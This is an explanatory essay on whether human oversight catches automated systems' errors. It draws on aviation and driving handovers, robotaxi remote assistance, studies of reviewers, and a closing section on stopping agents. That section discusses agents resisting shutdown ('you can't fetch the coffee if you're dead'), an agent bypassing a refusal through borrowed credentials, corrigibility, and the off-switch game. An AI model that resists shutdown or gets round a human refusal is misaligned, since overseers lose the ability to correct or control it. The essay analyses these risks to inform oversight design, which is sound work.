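The pilot flying took over within seconds. According to passages quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he moved the controls rapidly from side to side, almost to their limits, and raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The BEA attributed these excessive inputs to surprise and emotional shock. The aircraft climbed and lost speed until its wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

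The handover failed because neither copilot worked out what the aircraft was doing, even though the system recognised its limit, the alert worked and the pilot responded quickly. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* reports that neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure and that neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge had warned of such a lack of practice. In less than a minute, the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly normally.

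### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

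The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid needless emergency braking, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting. The alert therefore sounded with 0.2 seconds left, when the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

The operator was supposed to be watching the road but was looking at a video on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It identified her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each test car, and managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown an operator using a phone.

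In Tempe, the alert came too late for anyone to respond, so the handover effectively never happened. The safeguard depended entirely on the operator noticing the danger without an alert. She was the safety driver whose prosecution illustrated the moral crumple zone. The system's repeated changes of classification were a sign of uncertainty, and a more cautious design could have used them to slow the car and alert her several seconds earlier.

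### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can recommend attacking them or attack them itself. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British military inquiry found that the Patriot had used overly broad criteria to classify the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have shown that it was friendly, was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also had little access to information about other aircraft in the area, because the battery's communications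 equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew were in the loop and had the authority to hold fire, but they had no independent information with which to question the classification. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But the crew believed a missile was heading towards them, so waiting would have looked like the most dangerous choice.

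The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot deployments. Patriots could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, an error that occurs once in a million would probably occur several times, even if it never appeared in testing. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

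### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so companies employ people in distant offices to help. At most companies, they advise the car, which stays in control. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle. If nobody answers a request, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

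Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's robotaxis. The car sends a question to a pool of agents, and an available agent answers it and moves on to the next request. Agents may judge whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, but they don't watch any vehicle continuously. The car can reject their advice. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car resolves most of its questions before an agent answers.

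Specialist staff respond to collisions. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The car had braked by itself. A remote agent who needs several seconds to answer could not have prevented the collision.

A few remote staff can drive a car directly as well as give advice. Tesla's letter says its remote staff can do this at up to 10 mph if other measures have failed. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

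Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. It is hard to judge their workload from this ratio without knowing how many requests they receive. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that none of the seven companies the office asked would disclose how often people intervene.

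The companies say their vehicles will reject unsafe advice. This is plausible when an agent suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in the way, but a car that requests information it lacks is less able to recognize a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, but the agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt.

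In that case, the car had detected its uncertainty, stopped safely and sent a relevant question to a human agent, whose answer made the outcome worse. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a software recall of 3,067 vehicles after similar incidents. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, so it is unclear whether the agent misread the scene or received a poor picture of it.

### The San Francisco power outage

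On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

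Waymo (2026) told the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. It also reported that requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 pm and that some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

The vehicles made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and congestion, so it overstates how often dark traffic signals were the cause.

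City agencies described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They identified 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the outage. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, with one call lasting 53 minutes. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold.

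Most incident reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Stopping new trips did not clear cars already stuck. The agencies acknowledged that their records were not designed to measure the effects of autonomous vehicles and that some of the disruption came from the outage itself, but thought that busy staff had underreported incidents.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks. Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog rather than lost connections, but a single outage could plausibly both increase the need for remote help and weaken the connection used to provide it.

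### Why average demand is a poor guide

Suppose 800 robotaxis each ask for help once every 100 minutes on average, and each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds. Eight requests arrive per minute, which keeps four agents busy. A cautious company employs ten, who can answer 20 requests per minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in about one minute out of 10,000.

Suppose a power cut causes 400 of the cars to send requests for help at once. The ten agents need 20 minutes to answer them all, and the last car to get an answer may block a junction for that long. Answering every request within a minute would take 200 agents, 50 times as many as the average workload requires.

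The requests are correlated because one event makes many cars uncertain at once. A larger fleet makes this worse. If the company doubles its fleet to 1,600 cars, average demand doubles but random variation in independent requests grows by only about 40%, so the company needs proportionally fewer spare agents to cover that variation. The surge in a power cut, however, doubles from 400 requests to 800. Stopped cars also create congestion, which can cause more cars to stop.

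Average response times hide delays during surges because most days have no surge. Waymo says its agents usually answer within seconds, which can be true even if they take many minutes in a citywide emergency. A company can find out how well it handles a surge only by simulating an event that affects the whole fleet or by going through a real one.

Hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year would be very expensive, so it makes more sense to answer a question once for all the cars that share it. When a district loses power, one person can confirm the outage for every car there. Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, which informs the cars and reduces their requests. It has also added an internal alert for spikes in questions about dark traffic signals.

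This removes a human check from many crossings, and Waymo acknowledged that it added the check as a precaution during early deployment. The 7,000 crossings that day are some evidence that the cars can manage without it, but Waymo hasn't said how many of them involved an agent's confirmation. Marking a district also wouldn't help with a surge that has an unfamiliar cause.

### Disclosure and new requirements

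At a regulatory conference in January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, calling the information a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the totals three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it apologised for the disruption and described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, reported that Waymo still declined to say how long vehicles had blocked traffic, what its ratio of remote staff to vehicles was, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

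San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and joint exercises to test them. From July 2026, an existing California law, AB 1777, requires companies to direct their vehicles away from an emergency within two minutes of an official message. On the night of the outage, a dispatcher was still on hold about one of the vehicles 21 minutes after the city's first message.

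Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Senator Markey had asked the national road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance. His office found no federal standards for these operations, including for acceptable transmission delay. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres in the Philippines. Even the longer delay matters little for a stationary car waiting for advice, but a remotely driven car at 30 m/s would travel 7.5 metres in that time.

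### Safe fallback states

For most road vehicles, the safe fallback is to stop in a suitable place, and several companies rely on this if the connection to remote staff fails. Markey's office points out that this plan assumes the car can reach such a place without help.

The San Francisco outage also showed that a fallback that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe for a fleet. A car that waits at a junction where the traffic lights are out is safer for its passengers than one that drives on when uncertain, but it can block an ambulance, and dozens of cars doing the same can close a street. Designers therefore need to consider where vehicles will stop as well as whether they can.

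Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A Patriot crew could have safely held fire on the Tornado, but holding fire on a real missile might have killed them.

The closest a crew can come to stopping an aircraft in flight is to hold it in a stable condition that gives them time to think. When airspeed readings are unreliable, pilots can do this by holding a known nose angle and engine power instead of responding to the readings. On Air France 447, the speed readings were invalid for less than a minute. The aircraft was in level cruise when the autopilot disconnected, and it would probably have remained controllable if the pilots had kept it there until valid readings returned.

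## Whether reviewers catch the system's errors

People who review a system's output at a desk miss many errors, even though they usually have more time than a driver taking over a moving car and can often look up the facts. Most of the testers who saw a planted dangerous command in Claude Code approved it, and researchers have found related problems among teachers, recruiters and doctors.

Reviewers can err by trusting the system too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). The same person can do both in one afternoon, so a reviewer who often disagrees with the system isn't necessarily good at catching its mistakes.

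### Teachers and wrong grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether teachers would correct a score that was plainly wrong. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece looked at one piece of student work with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teacher could count them to get the right score. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the suggested score was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the score came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

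When the suggested score was too harsh, the teachers' own scores were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had suggested it and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for characteristics such as the teachers' subject, county and age, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested score was too lenient, whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI made no statistically significant difference.

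Errors remained under both labels, and they are at least as striking as the difference between the labels. The suggested score was wrong by three points, and even teachers who believed it came from a colleague left an average error of 1.4 points in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient one. Some of this error may arise because not all teachers grade by simply counting correct answers. But the results suggest that people are poor at correcting any suggested score, and somewhat worse when a harsh score seems to come from a machine.

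Familiarity with technology did not appear to make teachers less susceptible to the AI label. The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and no statistically significant effect on the others. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so this is only weak evidence that confident users are worse reviewers.

The task was deliberately easy. Teachers had a list of which answers were right, which they wouldn't have with real student work. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI or judge more independently. Each teacher reviewed only one piece of work, so the experiment could not measure how attention changes over a day.

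### Recruiters and lenders

A reviewer may also have to notice that a program is unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained programs to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality, which the "fair" ones left out.

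Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between these applicants in 12 pairs. They earned more if the applicants they chose had added more sums or repaid more money. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a fair program, and a third from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

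The professionals followed the generic programs as readily as the fair ones. Without advice, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair programs removed this preference, but the generic programs, which strongly favoured men, led the professionals to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants. The human check did not prevent discrimination, even though the professionals had been explicitly warned about it.

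The reviewers often rejected the programs' advice, however. Even when a program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either kind of program. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. A biased program can still change the overall result when people reject much of its advice, probably because its bias runs in the same direction every time while the reviewers' own preferences vary.

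In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a program and pointed out that they rarely learn whether their decisions were right.

### Adding a person to a prediction

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared decisions with and without a human check. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how well American high school students had done in a maths test. Participants could take each prediction from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

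People were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. The group that could not make changes chose the model 66% of the time, compared with 73% for the group that could. But the adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

These participants adjusted 63% of the predictions, so they weren't approving them without thought. But they were slightly less likely to adjust the predictions with the largest errors (60%) than those with smaller errors (64%). When they did adjust a prediction, they also moved it less if its error was large.

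This result is discouraging because it suggests that people may not catch even the worst mistakes. But the participants received no feedback on their accuracy, and they had only the student profile that the model had already used. If a student with an ordinary profile did exceptionally well, the model's prediction would be far too low and nothing in the profile would reveal it. A reviewer who could telephone the student's teacher might do much better, so the experiment is mainly evidence about reviewers who have no information of their own.

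### Medical imaging

Radiologists often have information that a program lacks, such as a patient's symptoms and history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied what professional radiologists could see when they assessed images. Information about the patient improved their performance, but AI predictions did not on average.

The radiologists gave the program's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own readings. Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent, and a radiologist and a program each detect a shadow that makes it 80% likely. If the two readings were independent, together they would make the disease about 94% likely. But if both are based on the same shadow, the second reading adds no evidence and the probability is still 80%.

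An earlier version of the paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the program alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the program. This is a strong objection to adding a reviewer by default, and it supports choosing carefully which cases go to a person, as in learning to defer.

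Wrong suggestions from a system can mislead even experienced reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images with a correct suggestion but only 20% of those with a wrong one. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

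Doctors may also defer to an AI when they have direct evidence against it. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes two experiments from July 2026 in which medical professionals assessed treatments for a fictitious disease in patients an AI had misclassified. The professionals tended to trust the AI even when the treatment results contradicted it.

Results were more favourable in a large Swedish trial, in which Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard breast screening, where two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with an AI program. The program determined whether one or two radiologists would read an image and marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.1 without it, and made 44% fewer readings with it. The trial shows that people and a program can work well together in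 a real clinic, even if laboratory experiments find automation bias. It did not measure how often radiologists rejected bad advice from the program.

### Why people accept wrong outputs

Automation bias arises partly because a suggestion changes how a person sees the case. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, with AI support either before or after they formed their own view. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. Someone who has already read "guilty" may look for evidence that supports it and give less weight to the rest.

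People also make less effort when an AI seems confident, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an experiment on online fact-checking, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants also responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. One of the researchers told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that when the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone. They could see its score and could have matched its accuracy by accepting it, but they put in less work and still overrode some of its correct answers.

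Reviewers sometimes skip even easy checks. Lawyers have cited court cases invented by AI systems, although they could have looked them up in minutes. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a researcher who tracks court decisions about such citations was finding about 350 to 400 every quarter in 2026. Nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers noticed and removed before filing, so the number can't be turned into a detection rate. But it shows that professional penalties and easy access to the facts are not always enough to keep invented cases out of filings.

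Another cause is declining vigilance, the loss of attention over a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this in the 1940s by having people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge's warning about plant operators drew on this line of research. Reviewing benefit claims is more varied than watching a pointer, so attention may last longer. But a reviewer who approves hundreds of nearly identical requests is doing a task much like Mackworth's.

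### When errors are rare

If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day will come across one error a week on average. If they miss half of the errors, they will notice one every two weeks. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time.

Warning signs are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose an unfamiliar account number appears in 80% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones. In a batch of 1,000 payments with one error, about 50 correct payments will have this sign, so a payment with it has only about a 1.6% chance of being wrong. If a third of all payments were wrong, a payment with the sign would have an 89% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who learns from experience that the sign is usually a false alarm will reasonably start to ignore it.

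People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues call this the prevalence effect and describe it as a problem for people who label medical images, fraud and product defects. An AI system trained on those labels may learn to miss the same things.

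Most experiments on reviewing AI outputs use much higher error rates because studying rare errors requires too many outputs. If one output in 1,000 were wrong, a researcher would have to show each participant about 10,000 outputs for them to encounter ten errors. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong, and every Greek teacher saw a wrong score. Other things being equal, reviewers of a reliable system will probably catch a smaller share of its errors than people do in such experiments.

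### Combinations of people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference. The combination did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but adding a person to an AI that was already better often made the results worse.

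The average combines experiments with very different results, as the table shows. All figures are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the combination outperformed the better of the two alone.

| Type of experiment | Effect of combining people and AI |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
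| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that illustrates the last two rows. In recognising fake hotel reviews, an AI was 73% accurate and people were 55% accurate. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at recognising when to trust the AI. The AI's explanations and stated confidence made no significant difference on average.

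Human review did the most harm to average performance when the program was better than staff at the decision. Organisations tend to automate decisions in that same situation, which is a problem for the usual justification of human review.

The experiments may underestimate how well reviewers can do with experience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined the same studies and found that a typical one had a single session, no practice and 30 tasks. Only 10 of the 74 publications had conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each task. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its outputs. But no study had randomly varied whether people received this feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain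 the result. Many reviewers also don't get this feedback in their actual work.

More recent evidence is also mixed. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science research can be reproduced. Teams that used an AI as an assistant did better than teams led by an AI, but no better than teams without one.

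### Average accuracy and severe errors

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their result doesn't settle whether people should review high-stakes decisions. Most of the experiments counted all errors equally, but a safeguard may be worth having because it prevents a few very serious ones.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Ninety of these errors cost $100 each and ten cost $50,000 each, for a total of $509,000. A reviewer catches four of the ten severe errors and none of the small ones, and also changes 50 correct decisions to wrong ones at a cost of $100 each. The number of errors rises from 100 to 146, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 98.5%, but the total cost of errors falls to $314,000. The review is worth having if it costs less than the $195,000 it saves, even though it lowers accuracy.

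The meta-analysis also could not have detected this benefit for rare errors. If one output in 1,000 is severely wrong, a participant who completes 30 tasks has about a 3% chance of seeing even one.

This argument shows only that review could be valuable. It depends on the reviewer in the example recognising severe errors more readily than small ones. Some severe errors are obvious, such as a command to delete a company's database, but the testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. In the student prediction experiment, people were slightly worse at correcting large errors than small ones. An organisation that relies on this argument needs to measure how often its reviewers catch the severe errors it worries about.

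### Child-welfare screeners

The best-known evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a program has given each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later have to leave home. For the highest scores, a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

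A technical fault caused the program to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the program, so they were not ignoring it.

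This evidence has an advantage over most experiments because the workers were doing their real jobs and nobody had planted the errors. They could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records, so they could assess the risk without relying on the score. But the errors were not randomly assigned, and even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. The study shows that people can recognise many errors in favourable conditions, but the workers still followed some of the wrong scores, so it doesn't show that people catch nearly all of them.

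*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a later study of four years of decisions in the same county, supports this explanation. The gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9% with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the program alone. In interviews, workers said that they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the program's limits. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so the smaller gap does not prove that the workers predicted harm better than the program.

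*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that workers decided how far to rely on the score partly by using details that the program didn't have. For example, a worker might know that several reports came from a neighbour in a dispute with the family, while the program would count them only as repeated reports. Workers also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the score.

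### Judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. They do not always improve on the score, even though they also have legal training, hold a hearing and have full authority to disagree with it.

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override an algorithm's score, because if the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method for this problem and applied it to bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm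 lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about human judgement. They analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the court received a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The assessment did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail. But following its recommendations in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. The two studies concern different courts and algorithms, and neither can show that judges in general are better or worse than risk scores.

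Overrides can also do harm if judges use them unevenly. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Other overrides are not mistakes. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges often gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores suggested. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, attribute this to the long-standing view that young people are less to blame for their crimes. The scores predicted reoffending, and young people do reoffend more often. A judge who gives an 18-year-old a lighter sentence may agree with the prediction but think it should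 not decide the sentence. Counting every such decision as an error would make judges look worse at prediction than they are.

### What separates success from failure

Independent information is the best-supported explanation for reviewers' success. Researchers tested it directly in the radiology experiment, where information about the patient improved performance and AI predictions did not. It also plausibly explains the success of the call workers and the best judges, but this is an inference, since nobody randomly gave some of them more information than others. Having the information is not enough, because doctors have trusted an AI over results that contradicted it.

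Expertise also matters, although the evidence comes from comparing groups, not from random assignment. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and human-AI combinations did better when the people were more accurate than the AI. The relevant expertise seems to be skill at the specific task. Teachers with postgraduate degrees were no better than other teachers at correcting the AI's grades, and most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm did worse than it did.

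The effect of error frequency is well tested in visual searches, but its effect on people who review agents' actions or benefit decisions is inferred from those searches and from indirect comparisons. No experiment described here measured how many errors a professional catches when only one output in 1,000 is wrong.

People assume that time matters more often than they assume it of any other condition, but it has the least direct evidence here. The experiments with teachers, recruiters and students did not vary how much time participants had. We can reasonably infer from handovers that a reviewer with a few seconds will miss more errors than one with an hour, although more time can't help a reviewer who has no further information to check.

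Reviewers need freedom to disagree with the system to catch its errors, but that freedom is not enough. The call workers kept some of it even when they needed a supervisor's approval, but that study did not compare them with workers who had more or less freedom. Sele and Chugunova randomly varied whether participants could change the model's predictions, and those who could did slightly worse than those who could not. The participants who could change the predictions had full freedom to disagree but no information that the model lacked.

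## Whether the system accepts a human decision to stop or correct it

A reviewer who refuses a dangerous action prevents it only if the system stops. That depends partly on engineering, such as which accounts the system can access and whether anyone can interrupt it mid-task. It also depends on the system's incentives, because a capable agent that benefits from continuing may look for a way around the refusal.

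### Engineering a stop

Limiting an agent's permissions lets a person block an action without the agent's cooperation. Suppose an invoice agent can prepare payments, but the bank releases them only after a manager logs in. The agent then can't make a payment that the manager has refused. If the agent has the manager's login, it could release the payment itself, so the refusal works only if the agent obeys it.

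Designers also need interruption points, moments when the software running the agent checks for a stop signal before continuing. A coding agent can have them between commands, but if a command has started a job on another computer, stopping the agent leaves that job running. Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm. An agent that halts after debiting one account but before crediting another leaves the balances wrong, so designers should place interruption points where the system is in a safe fallback state.

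Reversible actions also let a late refusal take effect, for example if the company holds outgoing payments for a day before sending them.

These measures may be enough for a program that only follows fixed steps, but an agent that plans towards a goal can treat the stop mechanism as another obstacle to plan around. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a machine with no survival instinct can resist being switched off, because that would prevent it from finishing its task.

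Soares and colleagues (2015) call an agent "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to build one. Designers can adjust the agent's rewards so that shutdown does not affect its score, or make it plan as if shutdown will never happen. They can also leave it uncertain about its goal, so that a person's decision to switch it off counts as evidence that stopping is better.

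### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of the idea about uncertainty. A machine is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value. The machine can act at once (bypassing the off switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Switching off is worth 0.

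If the machine acts, its expected payoff is E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities. If it switches off, its payoff is 0. The best expected payoff it can get by deciding on its own is therefore the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0).

If the machine defers to a person who judges perfectly, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0) in every case, and E[max(U, 0)] on average. The gain from deferring is the difference:

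**E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)**

This gain is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The gain is zero if the machine already knows whether the action is good or bad, and positive if both are possible.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| The machine's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −20 | Expected value |
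|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Acting looks worthwhile on average, but deferring to the person is worth 6 more than acting because the person blocks the action when it would be bad and allows it when it would be good. In this case, the machine accepts the off switch because doing so serves its own goal, even without a rule telling it to obey.

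People sometimes choose wrongly. If they do so at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring is 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e, or 7 − 13e. This exceeds 1, the value of acting, only when e is below 6/13, or about 46%.

Reviewers may approve bad actions and refuse good ones at different rates. Testers who saw a dangerous command in Claude Code approved it about 86% of the time. If the reviewer in this example missed bad actions at that rate, deferring would still be better than acting without asking as long as they refused fewer than about 12% of good actions. A machine can therefore have reason to ask even a poor reviewer, provided that reviewer seldom blocks good work. This calculation leaves out any loss in value from asking itself. If that loss were more than 6, the machine would do better to act without asking, even with a perfect reviewer available.

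Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general formula for a machine whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

**σ² × s − |μ| × P**

where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and P is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if the person pressed the switch at random. The first is what it gains because the person's choice depends on U. Deferring therefore becomes more attractive as the machine's uncertainty grows, and less attractive as the person's choices become more erratic.

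For this calculation, they assumed that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The experiment in which students adjusted predictions is a reason to doubt this, because the students corrected large errors slightly less often than small ones.

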